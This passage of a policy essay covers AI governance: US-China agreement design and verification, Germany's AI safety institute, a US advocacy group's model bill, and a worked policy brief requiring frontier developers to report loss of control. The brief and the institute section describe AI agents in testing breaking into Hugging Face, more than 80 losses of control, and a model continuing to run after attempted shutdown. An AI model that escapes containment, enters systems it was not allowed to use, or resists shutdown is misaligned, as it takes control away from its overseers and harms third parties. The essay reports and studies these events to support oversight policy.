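A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to obtain because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which takes as many Republican senators as overriding a veto. A president can still withdraw from one, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A political commitment takes only a decision by each leader, but the next leader can drop it just as easily, the way Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

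How hard an agreement is to verify depends more on what governments promise than on its legal form. If two governments agree to warn each other about dangerous incidents, neither has to inspect much. If they agree to test models before release, each can check some of the results afterwards by testing the released model. A limit on training compute is harder to verify. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to count the chips and examine records on site.

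A limit on using AI to improve AI would be the hardest to check. Inspectors would have to see what a company's AI agents and researchers were doing each day, which would expose the secrets the United States and China most want to keep from each other. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could do this inside American companies, but China is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit's report on Anthropic or to let that nonprofit into DeepSeek.

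An agreement with China would not usually bind OpenAI or Google by itself. Congress would have to pass a law to put it into effect, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The new law could let inspectors into company sites, with a warrant if necessary. It would also solve the antitrust problem, because it would legally require the companies to slow down.

### The dialogue with China

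After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. As announced, these were political commitments to talk, and neither country promised to slow its developers. Amodei praised the incident-reporting channel in his November essay.

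The American measures that followed were mostly chip controls, such as the November rule on renting chips abroad. Amodei wants both coordination on safety and firm export controls. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

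LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that US chip restrictions and a US-China agreement to limit the use of AI to improve AI work against each other. Without the agreement, China could put everything into AI-assisted research, hoping for a breakthrough that would make its smaller supply of chips as useful as America's larger one. If China signed while the restrictions continued, it would give up that chance and still be short of chips. LawAI concludes that China would be strictly worse off and would refuse.

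As a remedy, LawAI proposes that the United States give China access to chips on equal terms if China accepts the limit. It compares this to the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, in which each side accepted rough equality because neither could then dominate the other. LawAI does not want the United States to lift the controls in advance, since restored access is what the United States would offer in exchange.

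The strongest reply is that China may not be worse off under a limit, even without more chips. Automated research needs computing power to run the AI researchers and test their ideas. The United States has more of it, so an unrestricted race to automate research would probably widen its lead. A mutual limit would remove that advantage, and China would be giving up a race it would probably lose. China also has its own reasons to fear losing control of a model. The conflict that LawAI describes is much milder unless Chinese leaders expect an algorithmic breakthrough.

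The timing of the trade is also a problem, because China could receive the chips and then secretly break its promise, and the United States could not take them back. Washington could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in batches as inspectors confirmed compliance, and by tracking where the chips went. It would still barely be able to observe whether China was keeping its promise, whereas nuclear negotiators had an easier task because both sides could count missiles.

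China would also doubt whether the United States would keep its side of the deal, because the Commerce Department can restore chip controls as easily as it relaxes them. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act's permanent ban, a president could not offer China the most advanced chips without going back to Congress. That would make the controls more credible but a deal much harder to negotiate. A deal that Congress approved would be more valuable to Beijing because the next president could not cancel it with a new export rule.

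## Germany's AI institute and the hiring of experts

A government needs people who can test frontier models to check whether another country is keeping an AI agreement, or whether a developer's claims about its model are true. On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute to employ such people. Whether the institute can hire them will depend less on AI law than on German rules about public pay, annual budgets and the legal form of federal bodies.

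### An institute inside two agencies

Germany promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to support institutes of this kind, but it took two years to found its own. By then it had a more urgent reason to do so. Anthropic's Mythos model had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government initially had no access to it, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2*. In late October the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, was in contact with Anthropic but still had not tested Mythos itself, as mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reports.

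The institute opened in Berlin on 31 August. In its first phase it relies on the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator of telecoms and energy networks. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the BSI handles protection from attack and misuse (security), while the Bundesnetzagentur handles unintended errors (safety). Such errors include a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system missing a tumour.

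That division works better for cars and scanners than for frontier models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a system carried out a cyberattack its developer hadn't intended. Each agency could treat that case as its own or leave it to the other.

Most of the important decisions about the institute are still open. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a report that LawAI republished, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note that the council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while according to later announcements the institute will also assess the opportunities of AI and share its findings with businesses and civil society. They want the institute to cover some specialised models as well, such as genome models that could help someone design a pathogen, but warn that too broad a definition would overextend it.

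Nobody had named a director by September, when Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister for digital affairs, told parliament that the institute should be a team that could also help and defend, rather than a classic authority, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. The industry association Bitkom wants the institute to stay out of operational defence. On 27 October the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding.

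Even the institute's permanent location is undecided. Saarland offered to pay the rent for a time, Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will mostly advise ministries, sometimes with classified material, and because recruiting may be easier there.

### Pay and the case for a company

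Germany pays most federal employees under a collective agreement whose ordinary scale ends at roughly €100,000 a year. The UK AI Security Institute, which German ministers cite as their model, advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to £145,000 (about €167,000). Frontier developers pay far more than either, and the gap is probably growing. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's finding that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023.

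They suggest founding the institute as a GmbH, a limited company, with the federal government as its only shareholder. A company is not bound by the public-sector pay agreement in the same way as an agency. But becoming a company would not be enough to let the institute pay more, because it would still depend on federal money, and a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

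SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a federally owned GmbH that funds high-risk inventions. It has had its own statute since 2023, and Section 5 lets it decide for itself to exceed the pay limit if there are compelling reasons. Legislators reasoned that a company in a highly competitive field has to negotiate contracts quickly and make binding offers. An AI institute would also need such a clause, because without one it might lose a candidate to Google while waiting for a ministry to approve an offer.

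Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) asks for a similar exemption. Bitkom wants the cabinet to found the company quickly while legislators pass a statute, which would also make access to classified material possible in the medium term. If the statute came late, the company would have to recruit its founding team at ordinary pay. Bitkom considers that team and its technical head decisive because good researchers want to work with other good researchers.

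Bitkom expects mission, speed and technical excellence to matter more than salary in attracting experts. It says the British institute was able to assemble a team of leading researchers within eleven weeks because of competitive pay and a lack of bureaucracy. The British prime minister also personally helped recruit the first of them. Recruiting is harder for Germany at the moment because the government can't tell candidates for director what the budget, legal form or salaries will be.

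### Carrying money into the next year

German ministries receive funding one year at a time, and unspent money generally lapses. Section 15(2) of the Federal Budget Code allows an exception called self-administration, under which a body can keep unspent money and move it between approved purposes. SPRIND's statute applies this exception to 30% of its yearly federal funding. If the German institute had the same right and a budget of €75 million, it could carry up to €22.5 million into the next year.

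This matters particularly for a new body. Suppose the institute sets aside €15 million for a research team and its computers, but the team's leader can't start until January. Under the ordinary rule, the institute could lose the money or rush in December to spend it on something less useful. Bitkom's own proposal would make such delays more likely, because the government would release funds only as the institute hires top people.

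None of this strictly requires a company. Germany has extended self-administration to research institutions outside universities, and Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law body could get comparable freedom on pay. The British example suggests it could, at least in principle, because the UK institute is part of a government department and still pays more than the rest of the civil service. A GmbH's advantage is mostly practical. Drafters can copy SPRIND's existing statute, while an exemption for one ordinary authority would encourage other authorities to ask for the same.

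### What the institute might cost

The UK institute has £66 million a year, about €76 million, and priority access to public computing power. German proposals mostly aim for something similar. Pralle and colleagues found proposals starting at €60 million a year. Bitkom wants at least €100 million over the first two years, or €50 million a year, and at least €75 million a year after that.

The British institute's budget, which covers computers and all other costs, is about €300,000 for each of its roughly 250 employees. At that rate, €60 million would pay for about 200 people.

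The German government has not said which figure it prefers, and its budget documents do little to clarify this. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a November article in Netzpolitik, found that only three of more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's part of the core budget mention AI in their titles. The ministry announced €80 million to promote the use of AI in public administration and business, slightly more than Britain spends on its whole institute. Up to €250 million more, a sum that appeared in a mobiFlip headline about safe AI, is for a contract for AI platform services.

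### Whether evaluators should be separate from regulators

Much of what the institute wants to test is unreleased, so it needs developers to share their models, which no German law requires them to do. Developers share models with the UK institute voluntarily, and Bitkom thinks they do so because that institute's researchers are good enough to tell them something useful.

A developer has less reason to volunteer for evaluation if the evaluator might pass its findings to a regulator. This is a real possibility in Germany because the Bundesnetzagentur, which provides half of the institute's nucleus, also became the country's central body for enforcing the AI Act this summer, and the BSI has enforcement powers over information security. Pralle and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer shows an unreleased model to the institute, the Bundesnetzagentur learns of a problem, and it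 asks the European Commission to use its powers, which include fines, against the developer. The developer's lawyers might therefore advise against sharing the model.

The government has said the institute will not regulate anyone. Pralle and colleagues suggest that, to make this promise credible, the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold confidential information about particular developers.

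American aviation offers a precedent. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many feared it would punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing what it learns, although it passes on reports of accidents and crimes.

Companies have an interest in an evaluator that can't punish them. Bitkom's members include nearly all the global technology companies, and OpenAI registered in August as lobbying for a German institute, according to the Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). But the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025) shows that KIRA, a charity concerned with AI risks, also wants an independent scientific institute without regulatory powers.

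The case against separation is that knowledge is of limited use to people who can't act on it. For example, the institute might find that a model gives working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the developer might disagree and release it anyway. If the institute shares only general findings to protect its access to the next model, the Bundesnetzagentur will learn that some models have this ability but not which one, so it can't ask the Commission to act.

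Separation also divides a small supply of experts. The Bundesnetzagentur and the Commission need frontier AI specialists as much as the institute does, and three small teams may be worse than one adequate team. In September, Franziska Brantner, who leads the Greens, called for oversight on equal terms with the companies, citing the models that had escaped from their tests. A regulator would struggle to provide such oversight without its own specialists.

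Separating an AI safety institute from enforcement does not guarantee it access to models. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports that even the UK institute may have difficulty getting models before release. In June, The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* found no official word of successful cooperation between EU bodies and Anthropic or OpenAI on testing models for cybersecurity risks. The developers may fear European regulators, but another reason may be their close ties to Washington, which a German institute could not change by giving up enforcement.

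Separation probably matters most before a model's release. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it as a customer, and the AI Office can demand what the developer withholds. Before release, the Commission's authority is disputed, and voluntary access may be the only kind available. A sensible German statute would therefore protect what developers share about unreleased models, with a narrow exception for serious and immediate danger. Legislators would have to define that exception in advance, because developers would otherwise assume it covered everything.

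Founding a GmbH would not provide this protection. As the only shareholder, the federal government could give the director instructions and demand information about the company's work. The interior ministry, which runs the institute jointly with the digital ministry, also oversees the BSI. A developer would need a rule in the statute that stops confidential results from reaching the BSI through the ministry.

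The present arrangement has the disadvantages of both designs. The institute can't compel a developer to hand over a model, and a developer that volunteers one is dealing with two agencies that enforce the law.

### How four bodies compare

Germany's choices look different beside the bodies that already test frontier models in Britain, the United States and the EU.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office | German institute |
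|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over developers | None; access is voluntary | None; access is voluntary | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines | None planned |
| Staff | Over 250 | – | Over 125 in 2025; 36 in the model evaluation unit in August 2026 | Relies on two agencies; no long-term plan |
| Pay | Above the rest of the civil service | Federal civil service rules | EU staff scales | Undecided |
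| Yearly budget | £66 million | – | – | Undecided |

The dashes mark figures that neither Bitkom nor Pralle and colleagues give. The Commission supplied the staff total for the AI Office, but the British staff figure comes from Bitkom, which had a reason to make the British institute look impressive.

The EU's AI Office seems to have far fewer people to test models than the UK institute, even though it has the strongest powers and the UK institute has none. The UK institute has about seven times as many employees as the AI Office's evaluation unit, but the real gap is smaller because the British total includes managers and policy staff. The AI Office also has to produce findings that would survive a challenge in court. It hires technology specialists on EU contracts and can't simply match a developer's offer. The Commission can pay outside evaluators for some of the work, but the office's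 own staff still have to judge its quality.

Nvidia agreed in October to give the UK institute more computing capacity, partly for testing AI agents, according to trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*. That is useful, but Nvidia sells chips to the developers whose models the institute examines. A German institute that depended on such gifts would have to explain why they didn't affect its judgement.

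None of these staff totals separates lawyers from technical staff. The right mix depends on a body's powers. The AI Office needs lawyers to write information requests, hear a company's defence and draft decisions, while an institute that only tests models needs only a few. In its paper, Bitkom asks for technical talent and doesn't mention lawyers. That is a mistake if the institute relies on voluntary access, because it will have to negotiate a contract for every unreleased model it tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers will negotiate over how long testers may keep their results, who pays if someone steals the model from the institute's computers, and whether the institute may publish a finding the developer dislikes.

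## How an ideal proposal becomes a policy brief

German ministers agreed to found an AI institute before settling its budget, legal form or staff pay. A government can fill in such details later. Outsiders rarely get that chance, because an official who likes their idea but can't see how it would work will usually move on to something easier. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group started in Washington in 2023, tried to avoid this problem by writing an entire bill for Congress.

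### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

CAIP's founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, but they didn't put that in their bill. Green-Lowe, who led the group, says congressional staff tended to respond to talk of a ban or a pause with blank stares and a quick end to the meeting, but invited the group back when it talked about mandatory safety audits.

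The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its model bill, a draft for a legislator to introduce, in April 2024. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2024) lists the bill's main parts as permits, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to liability law, a new government office and emergency powers. None of these would pause AI development, but Green-Lowe argued that the government would need the same data and staff if it decided to order a pause.

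Writing the bill forced the group to make choices that a research paper can avoid, such as which department would run the new office. Congressional staff kept asking about this, so CAIP studied the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. NIST, the science agency inside Commerce that wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, doesn't regulate anyone. It might have seemed an obvious home for the office, but CAIP learned from talking to its employees that the agency did not want enforcement work. The academic literature would probably not have revealed this, because scholars seldom write about what an agency wants.

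The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) concluded that the Department of Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, who may have reached the same conclusion independently, proposed one that December in a bill on AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the AI Safety Review Office that the bill would have created within the department.

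In April 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress, CAIP published a second version that relied more on private auditors and less on officials. A developer would need an independent auditor's approval before it could get a permit to release a model (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards. Developers that spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt.

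The bill never became law. On the day the first version came out, it had no sponsors in Congress, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three of those offices accepted its edits to their own bills, but none of those bills passed. The group closed after two years for lack of funding, Kraus reported in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Some people familiar with AI safety funding also blamed CAIP's mistakes, such as hiring too quickly. Green-Lowe points out that Congress passed very little legislation in 2023 and 2024, so the bill's failure is weak evidence about the quality of its text.

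### Four questions

Green-Lowe has boiled the work of making a proposal concrete down to four questions.

A policy brief should say who must act, clearly enough to settle most borderline cases. For example, suppose a rule bans keeping hens in cages. If it applies to "the meat industry", small farmers will assume it covers them. If it instead applies to anyone who sells more than 100 eggs a year, they can argue for a higher number. If they would stop objecting at 100,000 eggs, the advocate has a possible deal, but if no number would satisfy them, their real objection is to something else. A compute threshold similarly gives AI developers a number to argue about.

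Green-Lowe wants a requirement to use an active verb with a definite object, such as "publish a model card", and to define a model card. "Parents must vaccinate their children for measles by age 2" is a rule, while "children should be free from preventable disease" is only a goal. Negligence law imposes a broad duty of reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have done, so Green-Lowe goes a little too far when he says that a law can't simply tell people to be safe. But a drafter who chooses a broad standard should do so on purpose, knowing that someone else will supply the details.

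A policy brief should say who judges compliance. This can be a court, an agency or a private body like the Marine Stewardship Council, which decides which seafood may carry its label. In 2025 Green-Lowe couldn't think of any body that ruled on whether AI developers had met a safety requirement. The EU's AI Office now has that job, and auditors in Illinois are due to start in 2028.

The penalty for failing to comply has to be likely as well as unpleasant. American drivers can in theory go to jail for speeding, but a sober driver who hurts nobody almost never does, so the threat of jail has little effect on how people drive.

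### Whether a government could adopt it

A proposal can answer all four questions and still be impossible to adopt. The writer of a brief should first check whether its reader has the legal authority to carry out the proposal. A member of Oakland's city council might want a local rule on reporting AI incidents, but SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject. Agencies have similar limits. The Commerce Department's November rule on renting chips is very specific, but a court could still strike it down because Congress may not have given the department the power to issue it.

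Cost and staffing are easy to leave until too late. CAIP finished estimating what its model bill would cost the government and companies in its last normal week of work, more than a year after publishing the bill's first version. A budget committee would have asked for that figure early, and would also have asked who would read the audits and whether the government could hire those people at federal pay. CAIP's bill did address hiring, by giving the new office special powers to recruit technical experts.

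Legislative leaders send a bill to the committees responsible for its subject, and a chair who dislikes it can often block it by not acting on it. CAIP's bill combined permits, lawsuits, data centre security and emergency powers, so the House would probably have divided it among several committees. A bill about audits alone would have needed fewer chairs to agree. But when a proposal is split up, the easy parts may pass without the most important one.

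Congressional staff often asked the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) what some other group thought of its policy, because most offices prefer to support bills that can pass. An advocate should therefore ask likely opponents for their views before the meeting. Opponents' criticisms also show where a text is unclear. One critic, Neil Chilson, claimed that CAIP's 2024 bill would regulate harmless systems such as weather models and make open-source projects track their users. CAIP's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models, which settles the first point. On open source, it answered that projects would pay no application fee and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which leaves open whether they would have to track their users.

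A proposal's timing can matter more than its quality. Green-Lowe thinks AI safety advocates wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent researchers and executives alarmed Congress but advocates had no concrete policy to offer. Other opportunities recur every year, because Congress always passes a defence bill and has to fund the government. CAIP therefore sent congressional offices fifteen proposals to attach to those bills.

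Finally, the writer needs a fallback, a smaller version that would still be worth having. CAIP also drafted separate bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers, which it thought had a better chance of passing. It is best to choose the fallback before negotiations start, when there is time to check that it would work, and to leave it out of the brief. An official who sees two versions will probably start bargaining from the weaker one.

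### Choosing the document

The same proposal may need several documents, because the people who have to approve it read for different purposes.

| | One-page brief | White paper | Model bill | Consultation response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | A legislator or senior aide | Committee staff, agency specialists, journalists | A sponsor's staff and the legislature's lawyers | Officials who are writing a rule or guidance |
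| Use | To get a decision on one request | To explain the evidence and compare options | To give a legislator text to introduce or borrow from | To change a text that an agency has already drafted |
| Common mistake | Asking for several things at once | Ending without a recommendation | Fixing details before anyone agrees on the aim | Describing general concerns instead of proposing new wording |

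CAIP published its 2025 bill with a two-page summary, an explanation of each section and a policy brief on the reasoning behind it. An aide could read the summary before a meeting and pass the rest to a colleague who knew the subject. A model bill doesn't need perfect legal style, because Congress's own lawyers tidy up drafts. Green-Lowe says a three-page bill can be enough.

A white paper can serve much of the same purpose if it is specific. Green-Lowe praises one from the Federation of American Scientists on an early warning system for AI, which specified a budget, a staff size and a home for the new office. A legislator who agreed with it could hand it to those lawyers and ask for a bill.

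Companies and campaigners write model bills. The Center for Technological Responsibility's *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* lists one from Workday, which sells software for managing employees, and one from a civil rights group. ALEC, a group that writes model laws for conservative state legislators, has a *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* that would create a state office to look for both gaps in existing law and rules that hold back AI development. A legislator with a small staff may use whichever text is available, which is a reason to draft one in advance.

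A consultation response is useful only if it arrives while the consultation is open. In October 2024 CAIP responded to a Commerce Department proposal that developers report on their most advanced models and computing clusters. It supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. That was sensible, because a court is more likely to uphold a rule that a statute clearly allows. In ordinary American rulemaking, an agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing in court, so even a response the agency rejects may matter later.

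### A worked example

The following proposal is an illustration. The group making it is fictional, but the events and laws it mentions are real.

One ideal proposal is that "companies should tell the government when an AI escapes control". Almost everyone would agree with this, partly because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. "Companies" could include a shop with a chatbot, and "the government" could mean the police or the Pentagon. The Hugging Face breach exposed the gap in California's reporting law, SB 53, so it is simplest to amend that act. The duty can then apply to frontier developers, as the act already defines them.

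The trigger is the hardest part. "Escapes control" has no agreed meaning, so the drafter needs to describe something an engineer could find in a computer log. A first attempt might cover any frontier model that "uses a computer system its developer has not allowed it to use". The best way to test this wording is to try it on particular cases:

- A company gives its agents permission to go anywhere, and one breaks into a bank. The first attempt misses this, so the trigger must also cover systems whose owner has not given permission.
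- A criminal tells a model to break into a hospital's computers. This is serious, but the model is doing what its user asked. The trigger should apply only if nobody told the model to enter the system.
- A coding agent deletes the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to use. This is an ordinary mistake, and the trigger rightly leaves it out.
- Anthropic's Mythos leaves a closed system because a researcher asked it to, and then reaches the wider internet. The first step wouldn't count, but the second would if the researcher hadn't asked for it.

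A model might also keep running after its developer tries to shut it down, without entering any new system. That needs a second trigger.

The deadline could be 72 hours, which New York will require for critical safety incidents from January 2027. It should run from when the developer has good reason to believe the event happened. If it ran from the end of the developer's investigation, a slow investigation would postpone the report.

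The Office of Emergency Services already receives reports under SB 53, so it is the obvious recipient. The attorney general has more power to investigate, but he is suing OpenAI, and companies would probably write more guarded reports to him. The reports should stay exempt from California's public records law because they may describe weaknesses that others could exploit. But reporting an event shouldn't protect a company from a lawsuit over it, or a careless developer could gain immunity by filing a short form. The drafter can use SB 53's existing maximum penalty of $1 million, which applies only to large developers.

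The proposal is fairly feasible. California can amend its own statute unless Congress preempts it. The FRONTIER Act would preempt it, but the bill expires in January, and its own definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control without injury. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that frontier bills in several states share the same core, so other legislatures could copy the change. The Assembly's privacy committee handled SB 53 and knows the subject. Trade groups will probably object that companies would have to report trivial events. OpenAI may be easier to win over, because it asked California in August to require more monitoring of models during testing.

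The workload depends on how many reports arrive. If five companies each sent 80 a year, and an analyst spent four hours on each report, the work would take 1,600 hours a year, or about one full-time job. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's count of its own losses of control, so it's only a guess at how many events would meet this definition.

The one-page brief might then read as follows.

> **ILLUSTRATION**
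>
> **To:** Chair, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection
>
> **From:** A fictional advocacy group
>
> **Date:** December 2026
>
> **Request:** Please introduce a bill before the February deadline that requires frontier AI developers to tell the state when a model escapes their control, even if nobody gets hurt.
>
> **Why now:** In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and into another company, Hugging Face. The Office of Emergency Services said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. SB 53 counts loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI has since told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests.
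>
> **What the bill would do:**
>
> - **Trigger:** A developer must report if its frontier model, without being told to, enters a computer system, network or account that the developer or the system's owner has not allowed it to use. It must also report if a model keeps running after the developer tries to stop it. Both rules cover models in training and testing.
> - **Deadline:** The developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this has happened.
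> - **Recipient:** Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives SB 53 reports.
> - **Confidentiality:** Reports stay exempt from the public records law, and the office publishes yearly totals. Reporting does not protect a company from lawsuits.
> - **Penalty:** Large developers face SB 53's existing maximum of $1 million.
>
> **Cost to the state:** The state would need about one full-time analyst if five companies each sent 80 reports a year.
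>
> **Main objection:** Developers may say that they would have to report trivial events. The first report can be a few sentences long, and several small escapes may be the only warning of a large one. The biggest developers must also prepare for New York's 72-hour deadline, which starts in January.

The brief doesn't explain what a frontier model is, because the committee's chair already knows. It also leaves out audits, liability and everything else its writers want to change about SB 53.

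### Two concessions

The trade groups might object that agents often stray into the wrong part of a company's own network during tests. The sponsor could then offer to exempt those events from the 72-hour rule and let developers list them in the confidential summary of internal risks that SB 53 already requires, usually every three months. Developers would still have 72 hours to report an escape into anyone else's computers.

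Under this change, the state would learn about some warning signs months later. That is a real loss, but the state's analyst could concentrate on the urgent reports. Only large developers have to send the quarterly summary, so the bill would also have to require a similar one from smaller frontier developers.

The trade groups might instead ask for an exemption for models under test. California would then learn about almost none of the events that prompted the bill, because the Hugging Face breach and the other losses of control that OpenAI disclosed all happened in tests. The exemption sounds reasonable, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and the EU's AI Act exempts testing before release. The bill could pass with it, and its sponsor could announce a victory. The injury condition added to SB 53 in 2025 weakened that bill in a similar way, with only a few words.

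A sponsor can catch this by checking every proposed amendment against the list of cases. If an amendment would mean that the Hugging Face breach no longer had to be reported, it defeats the bill's purpose, even if the change looks small.

### Whether briefs change decisions

Researchers have run few experiments on policy briefs. In one, published in 2012 as *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?*, Penelope Beynon and colleagues randomly gave volunteers either a brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition or a brief on another topic. The nutrition brief did little to change the minds of readers who already had an opinion but had more effect on those who had none. This is mildly encouraging for a brief on a narrow point, such as the definition of a reportable incident, because few legislators have an opinion about it.

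The best evidence on actual decisions comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those who came also received a printed policy brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders.

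About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. To estimate this, the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, found a gap of roughly 4 points, and divided it by the 38% attendance rate among invited mayors. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading, because keen mayors were presumably more likely to come. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points.

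The experiment can't separate the effect of the brief from that of the talk. The researchers emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and relatively few clicked on it, which suggests a brief works better when someone presents it in person. Reminder letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, and a trusted association of municipalities had organised the event. It would be much harder to persuade policymakers to adopt a duty that frontier developers oppose. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

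In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. City departments had tested small changes to their letters and other messages, often called nudges, with help from a national team of specialists. The cities later used the tested version in only 27% of cases, even though they had taken part in the trials.

The strength of the results made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the nudges whose results were negative. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial changed a message the city already sent or created a new one. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Their main explanation is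 inertia, since a city that already sends a letter every year will send the improved version without anyone making a new decision. Experts and practitioners who predicted the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

The finding concerns a city letter rather than a statute, but it supports the brief's choice in the worked example to add a category to reports that an existing office already receives, instead of asking California to build a new system.

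In an experiment reported in 2021, Max Crowley and colleagues connected randomly chosen congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later made more use of research in the bills they introduced than the other offices did. Because the researchers worked with the offices over time, the result is stronger evidence about relationships than about documents. A bill that uses research may also still be far from passing.

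### Research and advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks the AI safety field does far too much research and far too little advocacy. In 2025 he counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates. He argues that the main problem is that developers profit from moving fast, and that people already understand this well enough but changing it takes political work. He estimates that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a good paper will not reach that aide by itself.

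Green-Lowe listed eleven ideas that he thought nobody had developed far enough to use. For example, several people had proposed making frontier developers carry insurance, but he knew of no one who had worked out the minimum amount or what the insurance should cover. He wanted researchers to pick one of these ideas and draft the bill, contract or letter to put it into effect. He was trying to raise money for an advocacy group at the time, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check whether such drafts exist.

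One reader of Green-Lowe's list replied that a field should have many more ideas than drafts, because some ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful and it is better to find that out early. Green-Lowe agreed that there should be more ideas than drafts, but complained that the field spends most of its effort on ideas, even though coming up with an idea should be quick and drafting is slow.

A stronger argument for research is that it can be ready before politicians want it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from a careers charity, gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its researchers began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few officials were interested. When the government needed that expertise a few years later, they testified to Congress, and the think tank's founding director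 became an adviser to the president. The guide also warns that much AI governance research may be useless, and that even afterwards it's hard to tell which research made a difference.

Location checks for AI chips also began as research, a year before legislators introduced the Chip Security Act. When Green-Lowe made his list, he complained that it still wasn't clear how the checks would work. Advocates could get the bill introduced without settling this, but somebody had to work it out before the Commerce Department could write a rule.

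A badly designed advocacy campaign can also do more harm than a bad paper, because it can make an issue partisan or put a poor definition into law for years. Some funders therefore set a higher standard for advocacy groups than for research groups. That caution makes less sense when legislators are going to act anyway. After the veto of SB 1047, California was likely to pass a frontier AI law of some kind, and trade groups wrote to its committees without waiting for more research.

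Green-Lowe is right about proposals like the reporting duty, where the problem is clear and the remaining work is to draft a text and persuade people to support it. Another study of why incident reports are useful would add very little. His argument is weaker for problems that nobody knows how to solve. More lobbyists wouldn't help a government check whether a rival country was secretly using AI to improve AI, or help an auditor decide how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough. The right ratio of researchers to advocates therefore depends on the kind of problem.

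The present ratio partly reflects American tax law. Donors can deduct gifts to research charities but not gifts to groups that exist mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't fund such groups at all. Researchers at charities sometimes respond by avoiding recommendations, though the law doesn't require this. A charity can publish a nonpartisan study that supports a particular policy, as long as it gives readers enough of the facts to reach their own conclusions. It could publish nearly everything in the worked brief, but the brief's request that a legislator introduce a bill would probably count as lobbying, which charities may do only in limited amounts.
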